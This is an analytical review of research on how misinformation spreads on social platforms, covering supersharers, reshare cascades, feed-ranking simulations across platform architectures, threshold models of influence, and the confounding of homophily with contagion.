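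The cut-off at 100 reshares can also be misleading. If a measure reduces a post from 150 reshares to 80, the post drops out of the data, and the average size of the remaining trees may rise, so readers need to consider the counts and averages together. The January figures are slightly too low because some of that month's posts were still spreading when the data ended.

The researchers do not claim to have proved causation. They had no comparison group without the measures and no record of how many falsehoods people were trying to post. They rely on a judgement about what would have happened without the measures. Interest in politics normally grows as an election approaches, and it is hard to see why people would have lost interest in political rumours in late October 2020 and regained it in mid-December.

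That is a strong argument that moderation as a whole made a large difference, but it is almost no help in choosing between measures. Dozens of them started and stopped within weeks of one another, some acting on ties, some on ranking and some on particular kinds of content. The data fit the idea that weakening reshare chains works, but they would look much the same if demoting claims of voter fraud had produced most of the effect. An experiment that removed reshares from some users' feeds during the same election tests the first idea more directly.

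### A few accounts do most of the sharing

About 1% of Facebook users made most of the reshares of posts rated false. González-Bailón and colleagues estimated this figure from a panel of volunteers who let the researchers see their activity, because the trees did not identify anyone. Only about 3 in 1,000 of the people Meta sampled for the panel completed its first two surveys, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but weighting the panel to resemble Facebook's US users did not change the pattern.

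Research on Twitter found even greater concentration. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, matched 664,391 accounts to US voter records and followed them from August to November 2020. The 2,107 people they call supersharers, 0.3% of the panel, posted 80% of its links to fake news sites. The researchers rated websites rather than individual stories, so some of the links may have led to accurate articles.

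The supersharers' average age was 58, and 59% were women. At most about 7% of their accounts appeared to be automated. They retweeted a great deal by hand, and retweets made up 75% of the average supersharer's posts, compared with 33% for the panel as a whole.

About 5.2% of the panel followed at least one supersharer. Among the tenth of the panel with the most fake news available to them, meaning posted by accounts they followed, the figure was 22%. Supersharers supplied 24% of the fake news available to their average follower and were the only source for 11% of their followers. The researchers did not know which posts people saw.

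Supersharers posted 80% of the panel's fake news but supplied only 24% of the fake news available to their followers, because panel members also followed many accounts outside the panel, such as news outlets and people whom the researchers could not match to a voter record. Removing all 2,107 supersharers would therefore have removed about a quarter of the fake news available to their followers, and none of what the other 95% of the panel got directly from the accounts they followed. The wider effect might have been larger, since fewer people would have had these posts to retweet, or smaller, since others might have posted fake news in their place.

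Baribi-Bartov and colleagues conclude that acting against supersharers, or limiting retweets, could greatly reduce exposure to fake news while affecting very few people. They are clearly right about the number of people affected. But the average supersharer posted about 16 links to political news a day, and fewer than 3 went to fake news sites, so suspending the account would remove five ordinary links for every one to a fake news site. A daily cap on retweets would also remove ordinary links, but fewer of them.

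*A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) reports a similar concentration on Bluesky, a newer and smaller rival to X, where ten accounts posted 62% of the links to low-credibility sites. Only 0.08% of posts contained such links, so a few accounts could post most of them without being very active.

### Prolific sharers and influential people

These findings, such as 0.3% of users accounting for 80% of the fake news that a panel shared, can seem to contradict the best-known result in research on cascades. Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, simulated how people influence one another and found that, under most conditions, large cascades depended on "a critical mass of easily influenced individuals". Influentials, defined as the 10% of people who directly influenced the most others, mattered less than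 marketers had assumed.

The two results concern different quantities. Let m be the number of false posts that a person shares, and r the average number of further reshares that each one prompts. The person's total effect is then

m × r

Supersharers are defined by a high m, and influentials by something much closer to a high r.

In a hypothetical network, 10 people share 400 false posts each and 1,000 people share one each. The 10 are about 1% of the users and make 4,000 of the 5,000 shares, or 80%. Every share, whoever makes it, prompts half a further reshare on average, so a rumour spreads no further when one of the 10 shares it than when anyone else does. If one of them missed a particular rumour, its cascade would probably be about as large. But if all 10 left, four-fifths of the sharing would stop.

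Watts and Dodds studied what makes a single cascade large, whereas research on supersharers examines who keeps supplying material for thousands of cascades, most of them small. On Facebook in 2020, posts with small cascades (fewer than 100 reshares) together drew about 45% of all views of reshared posts.

Supersharers may even be a good example of the people whom Watts and Dodds thought important, those their model calls highly susceptible. Someone who retweets false stories all day needs very little prompting to pass one on. Such frequent retweeting fits a susceptible person better than an opinion leader with original ideas.

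The fit is imperfect because supersharers were better connected than most people. On a measure that adds up the connections of everyone a person is linked to, the median supersharer ranked higher than 86% of the panel. This is just below the top 10%, so many supersharers may also have been influentials, although the simulations used a different measure. Panel members were also more likely to engage with supersharers' posts than with other people's.

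In *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior*, Verdolotti, Luceri and Giordano (2026) distinguish "super-spreaders", whose own posts regularly go viral, from "amplifiers", who mostly reshare what others have written. When they ranked Twitter accounts by how much they contributed to the spread of low-credibility content, super-spreaders dominated the very top, and heavy resharing became more common further down. So there seem to be a few accounts with a high r, and a larger group with a high m that keeps the first group's posts circulating.

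A cap on resharing would restrain amplifiers directly, but it would limit super-spreaders only by limiting the people who reshare their posts. A penalty on the account itself, like the one Facebook applied to Pages, seems better suited to super-spreaders.

### A feed that no longer exists

The main objection to this view is that all of its best evidence comes from 2020, when Facebook's feed, apart from advertisements, drew only on a reader's friends, Pages and Groups. Every view in the study therefore came through one of these connections. The researchers identified which ones carried false posts, but they could not test whether recommendation to strangers carried more.

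Since then Meta has turned towards recommended posts and video. González-Bailón and colleagues anticipated this change, writing that Facebook might be "on the cusp of a transition away" from the kind of spread they had measured.

The old pattern could nevertheless have survived in part. Friends still supply about a fifth of feed views. For them to supply half of the views of false posts, falsehoods would have to take up about four times as large a share of what people see from friends as of what they see in the rest of the feed:

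(0.2 × 4) / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) = 50%

This view is plausible. In the 2020 data, large trees started by users were at least nine times as likely to have a false rating as those started by Pages and Groups. The gap was narrower when measured by views, perhaps four or five times, because users' false posts drew less than half as many views as users' large trees in general. At those rates, friends would still account for about half of the problem. But the rest of the feed now includes posts from strangers, which could be false more or less often than posts from Pages were in 2020.

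There is some reason to expect it to be lower. During the study, Facebook's rules stopped it from recommending any post that fact-checkers had rated false, while friends could still see the post with a warning. A platform is more likely to be blamed for what it recommends than for what a friend shares, so it may well police recommendations more strictly. That would create a new gap much like the old one. But this kind of rule doesn't cover falsehoods that nobody has checked, and a recommender can show those to millions of strangers before anyone checks them.

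### The missing measurement

A count of how many views of false or hateful posts came from friends, followed accounts, reshares and recommendations would settle the question. Nobody seems to have published such a count for 2025 or 2026. Meta publishes a breakdown of views by source, but only for all content combined.

Recent studies come close to providing this evidence but do not. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) measures the depth, breadth and structural virality of reposts for posts on X to which volunteers had attached corrections. The study had to infer the repost paths from timestamps, and repost trees do not count views.

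*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) compares whole feeds using data from the 2022 US midterm elections. Accounts with left-leaning networks encountered low-quality websites in 29% of sessions on Twitter's chronological feed but 6% of sessions on its algorithmic one. This appears to support the view that ties carry the falsehoods, but the algorithmic feed also showed far fewer outside links of every kind, so Twitter may have been demoting links regardless of their quality.

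For toxic posts, the result is the opposite. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes 1,120 artificial accounts that researchers ran on X in 2024. The accounts saw 39% more toxic content in the algorithmic For You feed than in the chronological feed of accounts they followed. But the For You feed mixes followed accounts with strangers, so X might have been recommending abusive strangers or moving the angriest posts by followed accounts to the top. Follow-only distribution would stop the first but not necessarily the second.

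## The view that the effect of ranking depends on how a platform connects its users

The first two views treat friend ties and ranking as rival explanations of how posts spread. Supporters of a third view argue that ties and ranking have to be assessed together, because a ranking formula can only select from the posts that a platform's structure makes available to each reader. The same formula might barely affect how posts spread on one platform and greatly affect it on another.

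They call this structure the platform's architecture. It includes what kinds of account exist, which can connect to which, and what each can do over those connections. They take from systems engineering the idea that architectures differ in flexibility, which is how many other paths remain when somebody closes one. A forum divided into separate communities has few other paths, a network where anyone can follow anyone has more, and a platform that can show any post to anyone has the most.

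The idea grew out of research on moderation. Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, examined Facebook's policy, begun in late 2020, of removing false claims about vaccines. Posts in anti-vaccine groups fell to about a third of what earlier trends predicted, but engagement with those groups did not fall. The researchers think people found the same material through other Pages and groups. Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that vaccine-sceptical communities' share of a large sample of tweets about vaccines rose from about 25% to 60% by the end of 2022, despite years of removals.

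Both results fit the theory, but neither isolates the role of architecture. Facebook and Twitter also differ in their users, rules and ranking, and the politics of vaccination changed during those years. Researchers can't rebuild Twitter with TikTok's structure, so Saeed and colleagues used simulation.

### How the simulated users see, share and like posts

Their study, from May 2026, compares four structures:

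| Structure | Accounts and communities | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit-like | 10,000 users, 100 communities | 2,000 |
| Facebook-like | 9,000 users, 1,000 Pages, 100 groups | 1.8 million |
| Twitter-like | 10,000 users who follow one another | 2.3 million |
| TikTok-like | 10,000 users, each connected to all the others | 100 million |

The researchers ran each structure with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first, and with a popularity-ranked feed, which puts the most reshared posts first. They ran each of the eight combinations ten times with different random seeds. A feed holds ten posts, so once it is full, each new post pushes one out.

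A run has 10,000 steps. At each step, the program picks one account at random. The account writes a new post with probability 0.45. If it doesn't, it looks for something to reshare with probability 0.25. Either way, it then likes one post in its feed.

Every post has a quality score between −1 (misleading) and +1 (informative), and separate scores for how catchy and how meaningful it is. Users reshare only posts that are above their own minimum quality and catchy or meaningful enough, choosing at random if several qualify. They ignore how many of their contacts have shared a post, unlike people in the threshold model.

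These rules make resharing a filter for quality. The program draws both the quality of posts and the users' minimums evenly from the range −1 to +1, so a post of quality q is good enough for a fraction (1 + q)/2 of users. That is everyone for a perfect post, half for an average one and nobody for the worst. The average quality of a post that a randomly chosen user would reshare is therefore

∫ q × (1 + q)/2 dq, from −1 to +1, = 1/3

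while the average quality of all new posts is 0.

### What the ranking changed

In this table, the first figure in each cell is for the chronological feed and the second is for the popularity-ranked one:

| Structure | Posts that anyone saw | Average viewers of each such post | Mean quality of what users saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit-like | 0.8% → 0.8% | 1.4 → 1.4 | 0.364 → 0.364 |
| Facebook-like | 8.8% → 5.0% | 38 → 115 | 0.409 → 0.481 |
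| Twitter-like | 7.5% → 3.5% | 43 → 180 | 0.423 → 0.482 |
| TikTok-like | 16.9% → 0.2% | 13 → 5,807 | 0.382 → 0.032 |

Ranking had no detectable effect in the Reddit-like structure. In the Facebook-like and Twitter-like structures, it roughly halved the number of posts that anyone saw and gave those posts three or four times as many viewers. In the TikTok-like structure, a tiny number of posts received nearly all the attention.

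The Reddit-like result is poor evidence that communities restrain ranking on the real Reddit. With only 2,000 connections, at least 8,000 of the 10,000 users belonged to no community. Among posts that anyone saw, a typical one entered two feeds and none entered more than seven. The feeds had so little in them to rank that ranking could hardly matter.

The small gain in quality on the Facebook-like and Twitter-like structures is also doubtful. Saeed and colleagues suggest it occurs because posts there must pass several users' quality filters before they become popular. But in their regression, which accounts for differences between posts, the effect of ranking is about zero on the Facebook-like structure and slightly negative on the Twitter-like one. Evidence from Twitter itself doesn't clearly support a gain either. In the 2022 data behind *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content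 Recommender on Partisan Skew*, the algorithmic feed showed fewer links overall, but for left-leaning and neutral accounts, a larger proportion of them led to low-quality sites.

### Why early luck decided the winners

In each run of the TikTok-like structure with popularity ranking, users wrote about 4,460 posts but saw only about ten of them, which is also the number of places in a feed. The earliest posts filled every feed and began to collect reshares. Each later post started with no reshares and ranked too low to appear in any feed, so nobody could see or reshare it. Saeed and colleagues describe no rule that would make old posts expire.

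The most widely seen post had 6,378 viewers, about the maximum possible, because 10,000 random picks from 10,000 accounts leave around 3,700 accounts never picked. Almost everyone who used the simulated platform saw the same few posts.

The mean quality of these posts was 0.032, close to the average of 0 for all new posts, so the ranking no longer favored good posts, but it didn't favor bad ones either. The mean for a single run varied from −0.243 to +0.439, a gap of 0.68, compared with a gap of 0.08 for the chronological feed. Random selection would produce a similar gap. The mean quality of ten randomly chosen posts has a standard deviation of 0.18, and the highest and lowest means among ten such groups usually differ by about 0.6. Resharing could not correct a bad selection, because among thousands of viewers, someone will reshare almost any post.

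However, the fall from 0.382 to 0.032 probably exaggerates how much popularity ranking lowered quality. The published rules put every new post on the TikTok-like structure straight into every feed, so with chronological ranking nearly all of them should have had viewers. Saeed and colleagues report that only 16.9% did. Across the whole study, users also reshared all but 144 of the roughly 19,600 posts that anyone saw. The program seems to have counted views only for posts that somebody reshared. If so, 0.382 is the average quality of posts that at least one user had chosen to reshare, and the average for everything in the chronological feed was much closer to 0. Popularity ranking would still have concentrated attention and made the outcome depend on chance, but most of the apparent drop in quality would come from the way the program counted views.

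### A simulation that seems to disagree

Two months later, Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility*. They found that the distribution of attention depends mainly on the ranking rule, and that the network only strengthens or weakens the rule's effect.

The simulation covered 1,000 users over 60 days with seven kinds of feed. Posts expire after 72 hours, and users react to them at random, regardless of quality. Some feeds choose posts from the whole platform, while others take 60% of their posts from followed accounts and the rest from the whole platform. One of the personalised feeds uses collaborative filtering, which recommends posts liked by people whose past likes resemble the reader's.

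The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every post or author gets equal exposure and approaches 1 if a single one gets it all. They also measured reinforcement, the correlation between a post's early reactions and its later exposure. These are the results on a network with a few very well-connected accounts:

| Feed | Current posts shown to anyone | Inequality between posts | Inequality between authors | Peak reinforcement |
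|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole platform, chronological | 38.4% | 0.68 | 0.26 | Too short-lived to measure |
| Whole platform, by popularity | 1.8% | 0.99 | 0.73 | About 1.0 |
| Whole platform, collaborative filtering | 99.7% | 0.19 | 0.24 | Below 0.02 |
| Mostly followed accounts, chronological | 93.2% | 0.57 | 0.33 | Below 0.09 |
| Mostly followed accounts, by popularity | 74.5% | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

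Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Saeed and colleagues treat whether a feed draws on followed accounts or on everyone as part of the architecture. Morini and colleagues count that choice as part of the recommender, and by "topology" they mean only how evenly connections are spread among users. When they move popularity ranking from the whole platform to mostly followed accounts, reinforcement falls from about 1.0 to 0.51 and the share of posts that anyone sees rises from 1.8% to 74.5%. By Saeed and colleagues' definition, this is a large effect of architecture in the direction their theory predicts.

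The shape of the network had a smaller effect. When everyone had a similar number of connections, ranking posts, mostly from followed accounts, by popularity produced almost the same reinforcement (0.53), but inequality between authors dropped from 0.72 to 0.43.

The results for collaborative filtering still conflict with this view. It drew posts from the whole platform, regardless of ties, but spread attention more evenly than any feed of followed accounts. An open structure is therefore not enough to concentrate attention on a few winners. The ranking must also reward popularity. Apart from collaborative filtering, the only unrestricted feeds that Saeed and colleagues tested ranked posts by popularity or by date.

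### Is the TikTok-like platform like TikTok?

TikTok personalises its feed, but the simulated feed ranked posts identically for everyone. A single popularity list could not have produced the cooking-heavy feeds in the audit by Kaplan and colleagues. With personalisation, a lucky early post could dominate the feeds of people who like cooking and never reach anyone else.

It is harder to say how much personalisation would help. In the simulation by Morini and colleagues, users reacted at random, so no post was more appealing than another. They warn that real collaborative filtering tends to favour popular posts because it is trained on likes that already cluster on a few posts. *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation* (2025) supports the case for personalisation. In its simulation, an unpersonalised popularity feed spread misinformation most, and one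 form of collaborative filtering restricted it. But in *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (2018), Germano and Sobbrio used a mathematical model of search engines and found that popularity rankings can help a population pool what its members know, while personalisation works against this. Personalisation probably prevents one post from capturing everyone's attention, but it does not necessarily make what people see more accurate.

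The winning posts in the simulation also kept their places until the end of the run, whereas real platforms usually drop posts that a reader has already seen. This difference seems to matter less for concentration. In the other simulation, posts expired after three days, and popularity ranking still showed people only 1.8% of them. Expiry regularly replaces the winners, so good and bad draws would average out over a long period, but a few posts would still dominate at any moment.

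Connecting everyone to everyone is a reasonable way to represent TikTok, where any video can be a candidate for any feed. But it leaves out candidate retrieval, so every user's feed draws on the same posts. It also makes the four structures hard to compare, because the TikTok-like one has about 50,000 times as many connections as the Reddit-like one. The differences that Saeed and colleagues attribute to the kind of structure could come largely from the number of connections.

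### Ties as barriers to ranking

Even with these faults, the two simulations support a useful argument about mitigation. If a feed shows only posts that arrive through ties, the ties limit how far ranking can push a harmful post, even though they are also the paths along which it spreads.

Suppose an account with 200 followers posts a false rumour on a platform of 10,000 people. If the feed draws on the whole platform, chance early engagement can put the rumour in front of nearly everyone. If the feed draws only on followed accounts, a high ranking might raise the number of followers who see the post from 60 to 180, but nobody else will see it until someone reshares it, and each further audience depends on another person choosing to reshare.

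A limit on resharing would do little on the TikTok-like structure, where every post is eligible for every feed from the start and reshares serve only as votes in the ranking. A cap that halved every post's reshares would leave the order, and so the feeds, unchanged. In a follow-only feed, resharing is the only way a post reaches people beyond its author's followers, so the cap and the follow-only feed would reinforce each other. Neither team simulated a sharing limit or a feed drawn entirely from followed accounts. Field trials of such feeds provide a more direct test.

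Ties between users only partly limit how far a post spreads. On the Twitter-like structure, the most widely seen post reached 3,401 users, more than half as many as the top post on the TikTok-like one. Ties also limit some authors much more than others. When Morini and colleagues added popularity ranking to the feed of mostly followed accounts, authors with fewer than 30 connections gained almost no extra appearances, while the best-connected gained about 10,000 each. Showing posts only to followers should therefore work better against a rumour from an unknown account than against one from a celebrity.

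A few recommended posts may be enough to overcome the protection that close ties give against a spreading opinion. Perra and Rocha (2018), in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics in the Age of Algorithmic Personalisation*, simulated 100,000 people who adopt one of two opinions according to what they see in a feed of 20 posts. When the platform replaced one of the 20 with a post promoting its preferred opinion, tightly knit groups whose feeds favoured their existing views held out longer than others. When it replaced three or more, the delay largely disappeared. The platform's opinion was bound to win eventually, because the platform never stopped promoting it and nobody in the model refused to change their mind. But the speed suggests that a feed with even 15% recommendations could lose much of the protection that ties give. The same groups were echo chambers, so a false belief that began inside one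 would have had the same protection from correction.

Both of the main simulations also hold ties fixed, although people choose whom to follow partly from what the feed shows them. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (Koley and Digrajkar, 2025), starting recommendations earlier or later changed how tightly users clustered by about 10% among 100 users and 6% among 5,000. These effects are modest, but a platform that switched to follow-only distribution would still have a network that its old recommendations had helped to build.

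Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, used a language model to simulate 500 users building a follow network from nothing. Half of each feed came from followed accounts and half from popular posts by strangers. About 92% of the resulting ties connected users of the same political leaning, and a tenth of the users had at least three-quarters of the followers. A false claim that suited one party would have met few barriers inside that party. When the researchers showed strangers' posts in chronological order instead, the most-followed user had 56 followers rather than 203, but the link between users' partisanship and their influence grew stronger.

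## Does research on large cascades apply to ranked feeds?

Watts and Dodds found that large cascades depend mainly on easily influenced people in a model where people influence one another directly and no platform chooses what they see. How well this finding applies to a feed that can show a post to anyone depends on how that model works.

### The threshold rule and the critical mass

In *Threshold Models of Social Influence*, Watts and Dodds (2009) trace the threshold model to the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who imagined a crowd on the brink of a riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 starts, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and this continues until all 100 are rioting. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1,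 the crowd is almost identical and the same person starts, but nobody follows and the riot ends with one participant.

In their 2007 simulations, Watts and Dodds let each person pay attention to only a few others, rather than to everyone as in Granovetter's crowd. Each of the 10,000 people influences a random set of others, and most of these sets are close to the average size. A person adopts once the fraction of their influencers who have adopted reaches that person's threshold. Thresholds average 0.18. Watts and Dodds start each simulation with one adopter and count how many others follow.

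If everyone's threshold is 18%, someone with five influencers adopts as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%. Someone with six needs two, because one in six is only 17%. Watts and Dodds call people who adopt after a single contact "early adopters". When enough early adopters influence one another, they form a critical mass, a connected group that runs through the whole population. An idea that reaches this group can spread across the population because each member needs only one contact to adopt it. By then, most of the remaining people have several adopters around them, so they adopt too.

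Whether such a web exists depends on the network's density, the average number of people each person influences. In a sparse network, nearly everyone is an early adopter, but they have too few links to one another, so cascades die out after a step or two. In a dense network, most people have so many influencers that one adopter can't sway them. Large cascades occur only between these extremes, in what Watts and Dodds call the "cascade window". With these thresholds, an average of 1.5 people influenced is near the bottom of the window and 5.75 is near the top.

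### How much the starter matters

When the average person influences 3 others, an influential (someone in the top 10%) influences about 6, but the cascades that influentials trigger are barely larger than average. In this part of the window, almost any starter can set off the critical mass, and no starter can do more than that. Watts and Dodds compare this to a forest fire, whose size depends on the wind, the weather and the fuel rather than the spark.

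Influentials don't usually make up the critical mass either. Under the threshold rule, people who influence many others also have many influencers, so they are harder to influence. In sparse networks, the early adopters were somewhat more influential than average, but not enough to rank in the top 10%.

The starter matters more near the edges of the window, where large cascades are only just possible. Influentials clearly start larger cascades there than average people do. Their advantage in cascade size is greater than their advantage in direct influence in a narrow strip near the top edge.

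Who starts a cascade also matters more if a few people are extremely influential. Watts and Dodds tried a more unequal network, in which the average person still influenced 3 others but the most influential person influenced 119 instead of 12. At the bottom edge of the window, influentials triggered cascades more than 10 times the average size, although they directly influenced only about six times as many people as average. But the network as a whole became worse at spreading things. The influentials' cascades were smaller, on average, than those that ordinary people had started in the more equal network. Because a few people had so much of the influence, the early adopters had less, and cascades died out more often.

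Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence "Paradox"*, report a similar pattern using simulations and data from a trial of health practices among 5,773 people in 32 Honduran villages. Starting with the best-connected people worked less well where ties were more concentrated on them, especially for behaviour that people take up only after several of their contacts have. Other trials of this strategy have had mixed results, perhaps partly because researchers paid too little attention to the shape of the network.

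Very well-connected people do help to spread things that can pass on after a single contact, such as diseases and computer viruses. Resharing a post takes almost no effort, so posts probably spread this way too. Watts and Dodds also tested a disease-like rule, in which each contact with an adopter brings a separate chance of adopting. The window then has no upper limit, because extra contacts can only make adoption more likely. Influentials still triggered only slightly larger cascades than average, because average people now triggered large ones too.

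### The network still matters

In these simulations, the starter matters little because a large cascade is possible only if the network's overall structure allows it, and then almost anyone can start one. The simulations therefore don't show that only the audience's mood counts.

A person's susceptibility depends partly on how many people influence them. Someone with a threshold of 0.18 adopts a behaviour after one of their five influencers does, but would need two to adopt it if they had ten. A platform therefore changes how susceptible people are when it changes how many accounts they pay attention to. Cutting ties could even make matters worse. If a network is too dense for large cascades, removing half of each person's influencers could turn many people into early adopters and make large cascades possible again. This could happen only with behaviour that follows a threshold rule, so it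 is a bigger worry for joining a movement than for resharing a video.

### Recommender systems were outside the theory

Watts and Dodds expressly excluded blogs, social networking sites, online forums and recommender systems from the scope of their 2007 paper. They thought a blogger's influence was more like a newspaper columnist's than a friend's. They also doubted that extremely influential people existed, since they knew of no study in which anyone had directly influenced more than 100 others.

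That doubt is harder to sustain for online sharing. An account with 10 million followers doesn't need to be persuasive, because it can prompt 100 reshares even if only one follower in 100,000 responds.

In 2009, Watts and Dodds wrote that researchers had barely explored how media and personal influence work together. *Network hubs cease to be influential in the presence of low levels of advertising* (2021) used simulations to study this. When people could learn about something only from their contacts, it spread noticeably faster if it started with a well-connected person, but that advantage collapsed once even a little advertising also reached people directly.

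Recommendation, like advertising, reaches people who have no tie to anyone who has already adopted, so it should also weaken a well-connected starter's advantage. But advertising in such a model reaches people at a steady rate, whereas a recommender shows a post to more people when the first viewers respond well. A popular account can supply those first viewers, so a well-connected starter may still have a large advantage on a ranked feed.

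### What large cascades on Twitter looked like

Goel and colleagues traced about a billion separate introductions of news stories, videos, pictures and petitions on Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012, before the site had a ranked feed. The average cascade had 1.3 postings, including the original, so each posting led on average to about 0.23 more. Only one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 postings.

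That still left 219,855 large trees, ranging from nearly pure broadcasts to long branching chains. A tree's size was a poor predictor of its shape. The correlation between size and structural virality was 0.2 for news, 0.04 for petitions and about zero for pictures and videos. Even pictures and videos with at least 10,000 reposts had a median structural virality below 3, close to the minimum of about 2. Petitions scored between 7 and 8, perhaps because few accounts with huge followings post them.

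Goel and colleagues conclude that popularity depends mostly on the size of the largest single broadcast. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) describes the same pattern on the Chinese site Weibo, where broadcast dominates the very largest cascades. The false posts that spread in long chains on Facebook in 2020 were therefore unusual.

Accounts with enormous audiences evidently did matter here, which seems to contradict the 2007 simulations, but the two studies mean very different things by "large." Watts and Dodds counted a cascade as global only if it reached more than 1,000 of their 10,000 simulated people. A tenth of Twitter's users would have been millions of people, while Goel and colleagues studied any tree with 100 postings. The critical mass theory explains how most of a population comes to adopt something, not why one link gets 5,000 reposts and another gets none.

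Goel and colleagues also tried to reproduce their findings by simulating content that spread like a disease among 25 million users. The simulation did not reproduce the findings when everyone had a similar number of followers. It came much closer when follower counts were as unequal as Twitter's and each posting led to about 0.5 more on average. Large cascades were then about as rare as in the real data, and their size was only weakly related to their shape, but the simulated cascades varied less than the real ones.

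When each post or repost leads on average to fewer than one further repost, a cascade tends to shrink. It can still become large if it happens to reach someone with a huge following before it dies out. Large cascades on Twitter therefore did not need a tipping point beyond which a post spreads by itself.

*T-RECS* (2021) reproduces the simulation and notes that it includes no recommender. The method of building trees would also miscount cascades on a recommendation-heavy feed. If someone posted a link and no account they followed had posted it earlier, Goel and colleagues counted that person as the root of a new tree. Suppose a platform recommends a video to thousands of strangers and 50 of them repost it. If none of them follows an earlier poster, the method would count 50 tiny cascades, even though all the reposts came from one successful post.

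### Popularity without friends

People can also influence one another without any ties. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so they could watch the same market develop eight times.

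In every world with visible counts, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose independently. Success was also less predictable, because a song could do well in one world and badly in another. The best songs, judged by the independent group's choices, rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible.

In the researchers' first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, and popularity became both more unequal and more unpredictable. The second design is closer to a ranked feed, but people may have chosen the top song either because others had liked it or simply because it was at the top. Platforms need to know which, because hiding the counts would help only with the first cause.

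*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) tested whether popularity creates more popularity. It reversed the true song rankings so that unpopular songs appeared popular. Among 12,207 participants, the false popularity of most songs became real over time, though the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole. The researchers set the false rankings, so the songs' quality cannot explain the result. A harmful post with enough fake engagement might gain a real audience in the same way.

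These experiments support the 2007 argument's claims about luck and susceptibility. Nobody in the music market was especially influential, yet small early differences grew into large ones. The experiments do not support any particular view of ties, because participants had no ties to one another. On a site with a shared ranking, everyone can influence everyone else through the list, much as in Granovetter's crowd.

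### When similarity looks like influence

When someone posts a link after an account they follow has posted it, researchers building a diffusion tree usually assume that the link spread through that tie. But friends tend to be alike, and might have posted the same thing anyway. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the problem with two friends, Joey and Ian, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian, they may have become friends because both love thrills, or the bridge may have been collapsing. Restraining Joey would also protect Ian only if Joey inspired him.

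The effect of a sharing limit depends on the same distinction. If people would have found and posted a rumour without their friends, hiding the friends' posts will prevent much less sharing than we would estimate from the tree. Shalizi and Thomas proved that researchers cannot separate influence from similarity by observation alone if they have not measured the shared trait, unless they make strong assumptions.

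Mistaking similarity between friends for influence can cause large errors. Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) studied the adoption of an online service by users of a messaging network. They compared people who had adopting friends with otherwise similar people who did not, and found that earlier methods overstated influence by 300% to 700%. Similarity explained more than half of the apparent contagion. Their own estimate of influence may still be too high, as Shalizi and Thomas point out, because they matched people on 46 measured characteristics and any unmeasured similarity would still count as influence. Easley, Patacchini and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, also found much less influence once they accounted for people's earlier choices.

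*The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion* (Bakshy, Marlow and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment that avoids the problem by randomly keeping some of the links that friends had shared out of Facebook users' feeds. It covered 253 million people over seven weeks in 2010. Users shared 0.191% of the links that Facebook let through and 0.025% of those it hid, so seeing a friend's post made sharing about seven times as likely. About 13% of the sharing would have happened anyway.

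This is strong evidence that ties on Facebook spread links, and that similarity between friends explained less of the sharing. It also shows that the usual signs of influence can easily mislead. People who shared a hidden link tended to do so soon after their friend, with a median delay of 20 hours, compared with 6 hours for links they could see. They were also more likely to share a hidden link if several friends had shared it. A threshold model predicts that pattern, but these people hadn't seen their friends' posts in the feed.

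Most of the influence came from single posts by friends the user rarely interacted with. Each close friend was more persuasive, but users had far fewer of them. Bakshy and colleagues infer that links on Facebook spread mostly after one contact, so the disease-like rule describes resharing better than the threshold rule does.

Ranked feeds probably make observational studies even less reliable. A recommender targets people with similar tastes, many of whom are friends. It could show a video separately to each member of a group of friends, and if they all reshared it within a day, the video would seem to have passed from friend to friend. Methods such as the one in *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* are designed to separate spontaneous adoption from transmission along ties, but that one has been shown to work on simulated data, where the right answer is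 known, and its accuracy varies.

### A model with two routes

In 2009, the news site Digg already combined ties between users with promotion by the platform. Users submitted links and voted on them, and each vote made a story visible to the voter's followers. Digg also chose about 100 stories a day, out of more than 16,000, for its front page. *Social Contagion* (Lerman, Ghosh and Surachawala, 2012) followed 3,553 of these stories from June 2009. A story typically gained votes slowly until it reached the front page, then much faster. On Twitter, which had no such promotion at the time, popularity grew smoothly.

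Digg kept its formula for choosing front-page stories secret, but it seemed to depend on how many votes a story received and how quickly. A few early votes from followers could therefore put a story on the front page, where many strangers would see it. If views were counted by source, those views would be attributed to the front page, even though the story might never have reached it without the followers' votes.

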